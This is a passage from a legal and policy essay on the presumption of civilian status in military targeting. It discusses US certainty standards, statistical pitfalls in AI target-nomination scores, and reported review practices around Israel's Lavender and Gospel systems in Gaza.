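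Nasu and Watts also ask whether a headquarters can overcome the presumption on behalf of the soldiers who carry out the attack, which the new text does not settle. If it can, the crew sent to bomb the store relies on a conclusion that someone else reached, perhaps months earlier; otherwise, the crew must start again by presuming the store is civilian, with far less information than the board had. The Manual advises confirming, during a planned attack, that the target is the intended one. This only partly fills the gap, because a crew can confirm that it has the right building without learning anything about the crates.

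Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objects to the presumption in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023). Cox argues that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status must be able to explain what would overcome that presumption. The Manual gives no such explanation. In the second part of *Practical Concerns*, Cox disputes Meier's claim about existing practice. The 2013 edition of the American targeting doctrine did not contain the word "presume", and a 2022 Army legal handbook rejected the presumption. A manual did instruct soldiers and Marines to consider people and objects of doubtful status civilian, but described this as more restrictive than the law required.

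This evidence weakens Meier's argument less than Cox suggests. If soldiers were told to treat doubtful people as civilians, they were following the presumption in practice, whatever the lawyers called it. One of Cox's contacts at the Pentagon said it would be hard to explain why an attack was necessary without information that the person is a combatant. Cox proposes that practitioners ignore the word "presumption" and keep the rest of the guidance. Every practitioner Cox consulted disliked the change. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that reviewers may not have changed what they do.

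### How much information displaces it?

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former tactical intelligence officer, thinks the argument over the word matters less than the missing standard for overcoming the presumption. In *What's In a Presumption?* (2023), he compares the rule to a criminal trial, where telling jurors to presume innocence means almost nothing until they know how much proof a conviction requires. Because good faith is a state of mind, Corn asks whether a commander who sincerely believes a target is military, when no reasonable commander would have thought so, has broken the law or committed manslaughter. The Manual's ban on speculation suggests that sincerity is not enough, but Corn thinks its drafters could simply have required the belief to be reasonable.

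Voss finds that requirement in the text's references to professional judgement and to what is "reasonable" in the circumstances. On this reading, the belief must be both honest and reasonable. This seems the better interpretation, since the reference to reasonableness would otherwise have no effect. But it gives the commander no threshold of confidence. Schmitt, whose conclusion Boothby endorses, does not think there can be a single threshold, and would ask whether the attacker was confident enough in the circumstances. How certain a reviewer should be, and whether a machine's score can help measure that certainty, are separate problems.

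Robert Lawless, also of West Point, turns this flexibility into a theory in *The Civilian Presumption's Durability*. Lawless argues that the Manual implicitly places the burden of persuasion on the person who decides to attack, but that the weight of this burden varies. The presumption is brittle for a squad leader under fire, who has seconds to act and may lawfully attack despite considerable doubt. It is durable for a headquarters planning a strike on one senior militant, which needs much better information because it has time, aircraft to watch the target and few of its own people at risk.

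This partly answers Cox's worry, because a presumption that gives way easily under fire will not paralyse anyone there. It helps less with Corn's question about what standard applies, because the answer is mostly that it depends on the circumstances. Lawless also warns that on a fast enough battlefield, the presumption might give way so easily that one could fairly ask whether it was still a legal presumption.

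### When the army sets the pace

In the squad leader example, the enemy creates the time pressure, but an army can also create its own by using software. Suppose ten analysts work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If staff nominate 100 targets by hand, the analysts have 72 minutes for each. If the army buys software that nominates 1,000 and hires no more analysts, they have about seven. If less time always meant a lighter burden, buying the software would have reduced the legal protection of every building on the list, although nothing about the buildings or the enemy had changed.

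Lawless does not argue for that result, and parts of the Manual count against it. The relevant circumstance is the time "reasonably available", so a critic can ask whether leaving only seven minutes was reasonable. Voss proposes measuring available time by how long the army can wait before it loses the military advantage or the danger to its forces becomes immediate. By that measure, the analysts have days for the store, however long their queue is, but may have only minutes for the van.

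Boothby offers another way to prevent an army from escaping its duties by creating its own time pressure. In a discussion of automated defences against very fast threats, Boothby suggests that the duty of good faith extends to the people who procure, test, install and monitor such systems. If that duty also covered nomination software, the ratio of targets to analysts would become a legal question at the time of purchase, when officials have months to consider it.

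A serious counterargument is that how much checking is feasible depends on all the circumstances, including other demands on the same staff. In a large war, an enemy may present thousands of real targets at once, and a commander who examined each for an hour would leave most of them free to fire. Software may also save analysts search time that they could spend on checking. Its effect on the presumption depends on whether the army uses the saved hours to examine each file for longer or to approve more files.

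An army can also reduce its "resources reasonably available" by cutting staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on an unreleased Pentagon report to describe how the department's civilian-protection centre lost most of its staff and gave up a database of records while building an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the defense secretary dismantled the wider programme against senior officers' advice, though the Pentagon may partly restore it. If having fewer staff automatically lowered the burden of proof, a government could loosen its legal duties by cutting its budget. A sensible reading of "reasonably" would exclude shortages an army creates for itself without a military need, but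 the Manual does not state this explicitly.

### Is a nomination information?

Suppose the file on the store records only that the software nominated it. An analyst might argue that the nomination is "information available at the time" and indicates that the store is a military objective. The Manual's wording is broad enough to make this argument plausible. Decision-makers may rely on information whether they observed it themselves or, as Boothby quotes the passage, "obtained it from other persons or means", which does not exclude a computer.

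But a nomination is a conclusion drawn from other information, such as phone records and drone pictures. If the analyst has already counted the phones and the crates, counting the nomination as well would count the same evidence twice, unless the software also used something else. An analyst who has not seen the underlying material cannot tell whether it amounts to more than speculation. If the software flagged men because they were of fighting age and lived near a fighter, its inference would be very close to the one the Manual forbids, yet the nomination would look the same on the screen as a well-founded one.

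Few soldiers could explain how a radar identifies an aircraft, but relying on it is not speculation, because others have tested it in similar conditions. A nomination could carry weight in the same way if reviewers knew how often similar nominations had proved correct in this town, against this enemy. Without such a record or the underlying evidence, a nomination gives them a reason to investigate the store but is not enough to displace the presumption.

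Companies supply much of the software and data. In *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* (2023), Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask whether commanders can be expected to interrogate information from commercial satellites or from firms that offer to make judgement calls, but they do not propose a standard. The duty to verify suggests at least that reviewers should ask what a nomination is based on when they feasibly can, since failing to ask is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible. In *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, Renato Wolf warns that systems which help select targets may contribute to mistaken attacks on civilians, and looks for practical ways to reduce that risk.

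A nomination can also change how reviewers interpret what they see afterwards. Just Security discusses a report on a coalition strike against a suspected Islamic State site. Observers had seen no overtly hostile activity, only unarmed men at a place with controlled access. The report concluded that this fitted the target's description, because groups of men were expected there. The absence of weapons was not considered unusual either, since the group hid its weapons. By this reasoning, unarmed men confirmed that the site was military, just as armed men would have. The account doesn't mention software, but an analyst who starts from a machine's label for the store could reason the same way about customers who carry nothing.

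The 2023 Manual mentions practices to counter such cognitive biases, but classes them as policy measures beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees, arguing that if an army knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets, and that training or a dissenting team would reduce it, then using those methods is part of taking feasible precautions. The same argument would apply to excessive trust in machines, which researchers have documented for decades. An army that knew its reviewers were prone to it could have a legal duty to design the review to reduce that risk.

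The hardest case is a procedure that lets unexamined nominations go ahead. In the earlier example, analysts examined 200 of 1,000 targets and the other 800 proceeded without review. The Manual requires a sincere belief about the particular "person or object to be attacked". A commander who approved the 800 together might sincerely believe that nine in ten were valid, as they were in that example. But that belief is about the list as a whole. It gives no reason to think that the store is one of the 720 valid targets rather than one of the 80 invalid ones, and nobody has tried to find out.

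### Why doubt favours the accused at trial

Suppose the army kills the shopkeeper as a suspected fighter, and a court later tries the commander for attacking a civilian. The doubt left by the inconclusive file should have protected the shopkeeper before the strike, but at trial it helps the commander, because the presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove that the shopkeeper was a civilian. If the judges cannot tell, they have to acquit.

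The prosecution must also prove what the commander knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. The United States has not ratified the treaty. Cox reads this crime as requiring awareness that the target was civilian. An honest mistake of fact excludes liability if the accused therefore lacked this awareness.

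Cox uses this to argue that lawful targeting need not begin with a presumption of civilian status, because the Statute sets a clear rule against attacking what you know to be civilian. But a criminal statute defines when a court may punish someone, which is a narrower question than how an attacker should behave. Under Cox's rule alone, an analyst who knew nothing about the store could approve it as a target, which even the 2015 Manual ruled out. Cox accepts that an attacker who fails to overcome the presumption, or to take feasible precautions, might still commit a less serious violation.

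An attacker must justify a strike because a mistake could harm a civilian, such as a shopkeeper. If the strike leads to a criminal trial, the prosecutor must justify a conviction because a mistake could wrongly punish the accused. An acquittal therefore does not establish that the review was lawful, let alone that the target was valid.

Machine nomination could widen the gap between the two. A reviewer who approved the shopkeeper because the software had marked him as a fighter can say, perhaps truthfully, that the man seemed to be one. To challenge that, a prosecutor would need to know what the reviewer saw and what else was available. If the procedure required reasons only for refusals, the reviewer would not have had to record either.

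## How certain must a reviewer be, and does a machine's score count?

Before a strike, a reviewer with the shopkeeper's file has to decide how much evidence is enough. The American standard is positive identification (PID), which means "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes this definition from a Joint Chiefs of Staff guide to estimating collateral damage. American troops in Iraq needed PID before any engagement.

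Positive identification does not require a name, so a soldier who watches a stranger fire a rocket has it immediately. But knowing the shopkeeper's name, address and telephone number is not enough if nothing in the analyst's file shows that he fights. The analyst would need to know both where the store is and what people use it for, because the Joint Chiefs wanted the object "functionally and geospatially defined".

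The definition of "reasonable certainty" gives no percentage. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, quoted in Just Security, objects that the phrase sounds like a fixed amount of proof, when the law requires only what is reasonable in the circumstances. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes the same tendency to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. Israel has also used the phrase, stating that in the 2014 Gaza war its forces attacked people only with reasonable certainty that they belonged to armed groups or were taking a direct part in the fighting. Neither country's wording settles whether 70 per cent is enough.

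### Near certainty, from 2013 to now

In May 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter policy for strikes on suspected terrorists outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that the person "is in fact the lawful target" and is at the place of the strike. It also required near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Both conditions had an exception for extraordinary circumstances, and the agencies had to agree on how to assess near certainty.

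The 2013 rules also required the profile of each nominated person to note gaps in the intelligence and any inconclusive or contradictory reports. Senior officials then had to consider "credible information that may cast doubt" on whether the person qualified. Under the same rules, the store's file would have had to mention a report that the crates held flour.

The words "in fact the lawful target" can mean that the man in the drone picture is the man on the list, or that the man on the list is a fighter. Just Security reads the 2013 certainty rule as covering only whether the target is present, and notes that the military's rules of engagement and targeting guidance set the standard for status. An army can therefore be nearly certain that it has found the man on the list and still be wrong that he is a fighter.

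In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for U.S. Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, which became public, with redactions, in 2021. The new rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but the standard for the target's presence is redacted. Human Rights Watch (2017), relying on press reports, said that this standard had dropped from near certainty to reasonable certainty. The rules also allowed variations where necessary. According to Gulf News, a review under President Biden found that the versions for particular countries often required near certainty that no women or children would die, but only reasonable certainty that no civilian men would.

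Biden's replacement, the White House's October 2022 *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, applied near certainty to status most clearly. It required near certainty that the person was a member of a terrorist group in an approved country plan and that non-combatants would be safe. Redactions again obscure the rule on presence, but another Just Security article, drawing on press reports, gives it as near certainty. The president could approve exceptions.

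President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules. Those rules were still the framework for such strikes in February 2026, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that commanders have also gained more freedom to authorise strikes themselves.

| Standard | Is the target lawful? | Is the target there? | Will civilians be unharmed? |
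|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Reasonable certainty | Location is part of the definition | Not covered |
| 2013 rules | Near certainty, on one reading | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2017 rules, in force again since January 2025 | Must be lawful, but no degree of certainty in the public text | Reasonable certainty, according to press reports | Near certainty, with variations allowed |
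| 2022 rules | Near certainty of group membership | Near certainty, according to press reports | Near certainty |

Lowering the standard for presence does not necessarily break the law of war. Just Security gives the example of a group made up entirely of enemy fighters, which an army may lawfully attack even if the leader it hoped to kill is probably elsewhere. The standard for status matters more to the shopkeeper, and it is the hardest to find in the public rules.

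The rule on civilians may also determine how certain officials must be that the target is a fighter. Just Security offers two readings of it. On the narrower reading, officials first settle that the target is a fighter and then consider whether anyone else will be hurt. An army could then be nearly certain of killing nobody else but only moderately sure that the target was a fighter. On the broader reading, the rule covers the target too, because an army that kills a shopkeeper by mistake has killed a civilian. Officials would then need near certainty about the target's status as well. The 2013 definition of non-combatants supports the broader reading, since it covers anyone whom the law of war protects from attack, including a wrongly listed shopkeeper.

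American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific have raised the same problem, although public accounts of them do not mention machine nominations. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon briefers said they did not need to "positively identify individuals on the vessels". They may have meant only that they did not need names, but if they also had no evidence about what each person was doing there, they had identified only the boat.

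These stricter rules are all policies that a president can waive, so the legal minimum still matters. Just Security argues that the law itself may require a standard close to near certainty when senior officials have weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no troops in danger, but that this may not hold on an intense battlefield. Geoffrey Corn, who criticised the American Manual for setting no standard of proof, has also proposed a very high standard for attacks on irregular fighters away from active combat.

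### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Press reports put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent, according to *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025). Such a figure is hard to compare with a legal standard because it can describe several different things.

In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2 per cent, or 20,000, are militants. Software flags 90 per cent of the militants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 18,000 militants and 9,800 other people. Of the 27,800 people on the list, about 65 per cent are militants.

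A reviewer needs to know what share of this software's nominations are right, which is 65 per cent. "Accuracy" can also mean the share of militants it finds, which is 90 per cent, or the share of all adults it classifies correctly, which is 98.8 per cent. Software that never flagged anyone would still score 98 per cent on that last measure. A reviewer who took "90 per cent accurate" to mean that nine in ten nominations were right would expect 2,780 mistakes on a list that contains 9,800.

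The list contains so many mistakes because there are 49 other adults for every militant. Even a low error rate among those 980,000 people produces thousands of wrong flags. For nine in ten nominations to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 2,000 of them, or about one in 490, with the same 18,000 militants on the list.

Suppose a reviewer then checks only that each flagged person is male, as press reports say reviewers did with Lavender. In the invented territory, all the militants are men and a fifth of the wrongly flagged people are women. All 18,000 militants therefore remain flagged, while the wrong flags fall from 9,800 to 7,840, so the share of militants among those flagged rises only to 70 per cent. Even when done without mistakes, the check cannot distinguish a male fighter from a male shopkeeper. To reach 95 per cent, a check that kept every militant flagged would have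 to remove about nine-tenths of the 9,800 wrong flags.

In the earlier model, a reviewer who thought a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed target refused anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being an invalid target. A man who has passed the sex check has a 30 per cent chance of being invalid, so without more evidence that reviewer would refuse every man on the list.

### Why a score of 80 is not 80 per cent certainty

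Many systems give each person a score, which may look like a degree of certainty. Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the people who score 80 are militants. Uncalibrated scores may still rank people usefully, with militants mostly near the top, but someone who scores 80 could have a 40 per cent probability of being a militant. An army can find out whether its scores are calibrated only by checking them against cases where it knows the truth.

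Software that is calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another. If the army takes the invented software to a region of the same size where only 0.5 per cent of adults are militants, and the error rates stay the same, it flags 4,500 militants and 9,950 other people, so only 31 per cent of those flagged are militants. The same thing can happen in the original region if militants leave a town and civilians stay. Wolf describes another way the software can fail. If the militants in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of membership. It may then flag many civilians in a place where civilians belong to the first group.

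People make the same mistake without software when they borrow an error rate from a different setting. Michigan Public (2025) reported a letter to Senator Rand Paul showing that 21 per cent of Coast Guard interdictions turned up no drugs, and took this to suggest that at least one in five of the boat strikes could be mistaken. That would follow only if the military chose its boats about as well as the Coast Guard does, and it may choose them better or worse.

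Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group of people with similar records. One of the signs reportedly used in Gaza was changing phones every few months. A reviewer who knows that a nominated shopkeeper sells second-hand phones has reason to doubt a score of 80 that rests partly on this sign. Eight in ten people with such records may be militants, but the reviewer has information about this shopkeeper that the software did not use.

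A reviewer who applies the list's overall share of militants to a man just above the cut-off will also be too confident. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every suspicious sign are militants 99 per cent of the time, but only half of all militants show every sign. In the invented territory, a cut-off that required every sign would flag 10,000 militants and about 100 other people. Lowering it to produce the original list would add 8,000 militants and about 9,700 other people. The original list is still 65 per cent militants overall, but only 45 per cent of the people added by the lower cut-off are militants.

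Statistics alone don't determine which cut-off is correct. The strict one leaves 10,000 militants unflagged, and they may kill soldiers or civilians. Wolf argues that a commander has to measure both kinds of error and weigh them against each other. The reviewer's decision is separate, because a commander's willingness to accept more mistakes across the list does not strengthen the evidence against the shopkeeper.

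### Trusting the system instead of judging the target

The meaning of positive identification can change without anyone rewriting the rule. An army's staff might check several hundred of its software's nominations by hand, find that nine in ten are right, and recommend the software, which commanders then approve. From then on, an analyst would confirm only that a nomination came from the approved software, that the score is above the cut-off and that the person is male. The analyst could be certain of all three and still not know whether the person has ever helped a fighter.

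At this point the analyst is confirming that a trusted system produced the nomination. The form may still have a box marked "positive identification", and the analyst may tick it honestly, believing that the test proved the system reliable enough. But the test established only the system's average accuracy, which may no longer apply if commanders have since lowered the cut-off or moved the software to another town. If the staff who ran the test relied on the same phone records as the software, they may have measured only how often people and software draw the same conclusion from the same data.

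One defence of this arrangement is that soldiers have always relied on general signs. As Wolf points out, enemy soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is only a sign of membership. Rules of engagement can declare a whole force hostile, after which troops may attack its members once they have positively identified them, without investigating each soldier's biography. It would be inconsistent to accept a uniform as evidence and reject a pattern of phone use just because the pattern is statistical.

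But a uniform is usually much stronger evidence than the pattern, since civilians rarely wear one in a war between regular armies. A soldier can also see some of the exceptions, such as a man in uniform with his hands up, whereas an analyst who sees only a name and a score cannot see that the shopkeeper sells phones. The pattern could still help justify a strike if testing showed it to be nearly as reliable as a uniform, or if the analyst found other evidence to support it.

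Reviewers can also turn identification into a formality without any software. The British disarmament group Article 36 (2022) describes how those involved in an American strike on vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, already wanted to strike and tried to make it justifiable under the rules, partly by identifying weapons and "military aged males" on board. A machine's nomination could likewise give a reviewer who already favours a strike an official reason to approve it.

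### Does relying on a recommendation satisfy the duty to verify?

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not specify a method, so it neither forbids software nor makes its output sufficient. Wolf argues that the duty begins long before an analyst sees a name, and that it covers the choice of method, the signs that the software looks for, the cut-off, and the tracking of the person afterwards. Otherwise an army could undo great care at one stage by being careless at the next.

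On Wolf's account, the first precaution is to measure how often the system is wrong. An army that has not done this cannot tell whether its software and reviewers together distinguish civilians from fighters well enough. If the error rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits. If the error rate is lower, the army must take further precautions when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving the error rate benefits civilians more when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in a hundred is.

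Relying on a recommendation could therefore be lawful in some cases. If a system is almost always right about enemy tanks and a further check would let them escape, a brief look may be all that is feasible. Relying on a recommendation is much harder to defend in the invented territory, where three in ten of the men who pass the sex check are not militants. If an analyst could rule out many of the non-militants by reading their files for 20 minutes, and nothing urgent prevented it, the duty would require the analyst to do so. But slower targeting counts as a military disadvantage, so an army that sets itself a fast pace could still argue that reading the files was not feasible.

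Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch the software's mistakes. The reviewer can apply a test the software did not use, as in the sex check, or look at some of the underlying data and judge whether the conclusion seems plausible. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in the time available. A plausibility check requires access to some of the data, and its value probably depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the system is to understand. Andersin also concludes that commanders need enough time to verify machine-generated targets and a better technical understanding of the systems.

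The case for machine evidence is strongest where the software recognises physical objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that in wars between regular armies, distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets is often simple object recognition, and that machines can already recognise uniforms and some gestures of surrender. The possibility of error does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, but that standard can also count against a reviewer who could easily have opened the file and did not. The article concerns weapons that choose their own targets, and its clearest examples are tanks and soldiers in uniform, which are much easier cases than a man in ordinary clothes behind a shop counter.

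Machine evidence can also make a reviewer more certain about who is a militant. In the invented territory, suppose investigators find intercepted calls about weapons for 40 per cent of militants and 2 per cent of everyone else, many of whom are only repeating gossip. Among all adults with such a call, 29 per cent are militants. If the calls and the software's flags are independent within each group, 97 per cent of the people with both are militants. A reviewer who ignored the software would have much weaker grounds for a strike, and might find it harder to clear people suspected only because of a call. If the software had already used the calls, finding one in the file would add much less certainty.

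Wolf sees no inherent reason why a machine should make more mistakes than people do. A fair test would compare the same reviewers with and without the software, on similar cases and with the same amount of time. Outsiders cannot easily run that test because, as Wolf notes, reliable and detailed accounts of how armies use these systems are scarce.

Andersin finds that facial recognition can make identification more accurate, depending on the conditions in which it is used. It can help to establish that the man at the door is the shopkeeper, but not that he is a fighter. If the list is wrong about him, more accurate recognition makes the strike more likely to kill him.

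When one system classifies people as militants and another locates them, errors can occur at both stages. In the invented territory, 70 per cent of the men who passed the sex check were militants. If the tracking software finds the right man 90 per cent of the time, whether or not he is a militant, and otherwise leads to a civilian, only 63 per cent of strikes are aimed at militants.

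## What did Israel's reviewers have to do to approve or refuse?

In the invented territory, reviewers checked only that each flagged person was male. Six Israeli intelligence officers say they did much the same in Gaza in late 2023. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that their rules allowed it. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about how much that person had to find out first.

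### Before and after 7 October

Before the war, approving a person as a target took a lot of work. An officer had to show that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his contact details and his home, and establish when he was there. The list of such targets held a few dozen names. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that analysts needed at least two independent sources for anything they added to the "target bank", the military's stock of vetted targets, and had to keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each entry. Officers also told the Guardian that several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

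Nearly all of this work was needed only to approve a name. If an analyst found only one source, or the lawyer did not sign, the name presumably stayed out of the bank.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Kingsley (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that the military leadership changed its rules at one o'clock that afternoon, letting mid-ranking officers strike militants of any rank and risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. The air force used up much of the target bank within days. The military now wanted to find tens of thousands of junior fighters, and the old method could not produce names fast enough.

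### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known militants. The people who scored above a threshold, about 37,000 at the peak, became potential targets. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the military lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets. When the military defined "operative" more broadly, the list came to include many police officers and civil defence workers.

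For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying links to Hamas. Based on that result, the army gave officers general permission to adopt its lists. From then on, the officers said, they were in effect required to treat a listing as an order. They did not have to ask why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

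The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent appears to be the share of its nominations that were correct. A sample of 300 would estimate that share to within three or four percentage points, but only for the threshold in use at the time, and the share does not show whether a particular man was correctly nominated. A link to Hamas is also a looser test than membership of its military wing. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

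The only remaining check was whether the target was male, which officers could establish by listening to a voice on the phone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person and got through dozens a day. If the voice was a woman's, officers assumed the machine had made a mistake, because the military wings have no women. People in Gaza often pass their phones around, so the check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but it would miss one he had given to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

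A man who passed this check could be bombed if the estimated number of civilian deaths was within a limit. For junior militants, the officers remembered a limit of 15 or 20 civilians per strike. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and then rose again. This second check therefore stopped some strikes, but it tested who else was in the house, not whether the man was a fighter.

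The name then went into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when the person came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One officer described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, without orders, because the number of attacks had dropped. Checking those voices at 20 seconds each would have taken 6 hours and 40 minutes, and it is unclear whether anyone did it. B. also said that staff "didn't go through them one by one", which is hard to reconcile with 20 seconds for each person, so some people on the list may not have had even that check.

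The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's "target factory" around the clock. Reviewing 37,000 names for an hour each would have taken about 123 hours per soldier, or roughly ten 12-hour shifts. This estimate is rough because many of the soldiers had other work and the list kept changing, but it suggests that the 20-second reviews were due as much to the pace commanders wanted as to a shortage of people. One officer defended the short reviews, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the errors.

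### From two pieces of intelligence to one, and sometimes none

Later reporting describes a less uniform procedure. Two people told The Washington Post that, at the outset of the war, the military cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to validate a Lavender prediction from two to one. This requirement was for pieces of intelligence, so it does not show how many reviewers looked at a name. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. In other cases, vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. One person familiar with the work thought halving it was acceptable in a war, and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work".

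At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his own part in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, it was enough that Lavender listed him. Abraham likewise said in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024) that the male-only check was the protocol "in certain areas" of the military. Some junior officers found it so outrageous that they checked more than they had to. The 20-second figure therefore comes from one officer's account of one version of the review, and nobody outside the military knows how common that version was.

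It is also unclear how long it lasted. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped to save bombs. But the general permission to use Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Abraham told The New Yorker that the bombing of alleged militants in their family homes was most common in the first two months.

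The military later made some strikes harder to approve. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. These changes addressed the risk to civilians. Neither newspaper reported that the military had again required a second piece of intelligence about the target.

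Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel describe the use of automated software and pre-authorised civilian deaths in *NAZA*, a documentary awaiting global release. It also reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, by Bulos for the Los Angeles Times, investigates how phone data lead to strikes in Lebanon.

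### Buildings and the Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to target, including the homes of suspected militants. It draws on many smaller programs, one of which searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

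According to The Washington Post, an analyst vets each of the Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) describes a less careful process. A former intelligence officer said that a person would look at the targets before each attack but need not spend long on them. Someone who had worked in the military's target-production division described following a checklist, with no time to examine a target in depth, and feeling judged by the number of targets produced. The 20-second figure and the male-only check come from accounts of Lavender, not the Gospel.

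More time to review buildings might not have led to more refusals. A source who took part in earlier offensives said staff were asked to find high-rises in which half a floor could be attributed to Hamas. A former intelligence official said that because Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so. By that test, the general store would qualify if a Hamas spokesman rented the room upstairs. An analyst could spend all day confirming that link and still have to approve the target. The IDF's stated test is stricter and requires a building to make an effective contribution to military action. Its spokesman said the high-rises it bombed in October 2023 held Hamas headquarters and other military assets.

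### The military's account

In the fullest official description of the review (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026), approval takes several people. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must then decide whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. When the Gospel suggests a target, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, using the sources behind it and any other relevant information. According to the IDF, being listed in the Lavender database is never enough to make someone a target.

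The IDF adds that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". Under that rule, officers would have had to examine each person whether a sample check found a tool 90 or 99 per cent accurate. The IDF also says it weighs the expected civilian harm separately for each strike and that its tools reduce mistakes by bringing relevant intelligence to the analyst's attention. In its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system to try to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

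This account deserves weight as evidence of what the rules require, but less as evidence of what happened in October 2023. The IDF summarises its standing procedure without reproducing it, and does not date the regulations it describes as "in force". It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods had remained lawful.

### Can both accounts be true?

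Elliott noted in April 2024 that critics had called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", while the IDF called it simply a database. The two sides may disagree less about what Lavender is than these descriptions suggest. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it to Kingsley as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the IDF's description. A database can also contain scores, and three people told The Washington Post that Lavender did score people, as Abraham's sources had said. But their account contradicts the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist.

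| | Officers' accounts | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people as likely militants | Cross-references existing intelligence |
| Evidence needed to approve a person | Varied by unit: from overhearing him discuss his role to a listing and a male voice | Independent examination by an analyst, in every case |
| Civilian harm | Fixed limits for junior militants | Separate assessment for each strike |
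| Written reasons for refusing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two accounts of civilian harm are partly compatible, because an officer could assess every strike individually and still approve any that fell under a limit of 20 civilian deaths. But Abraham's sources said that nobody assessed strikes individually.

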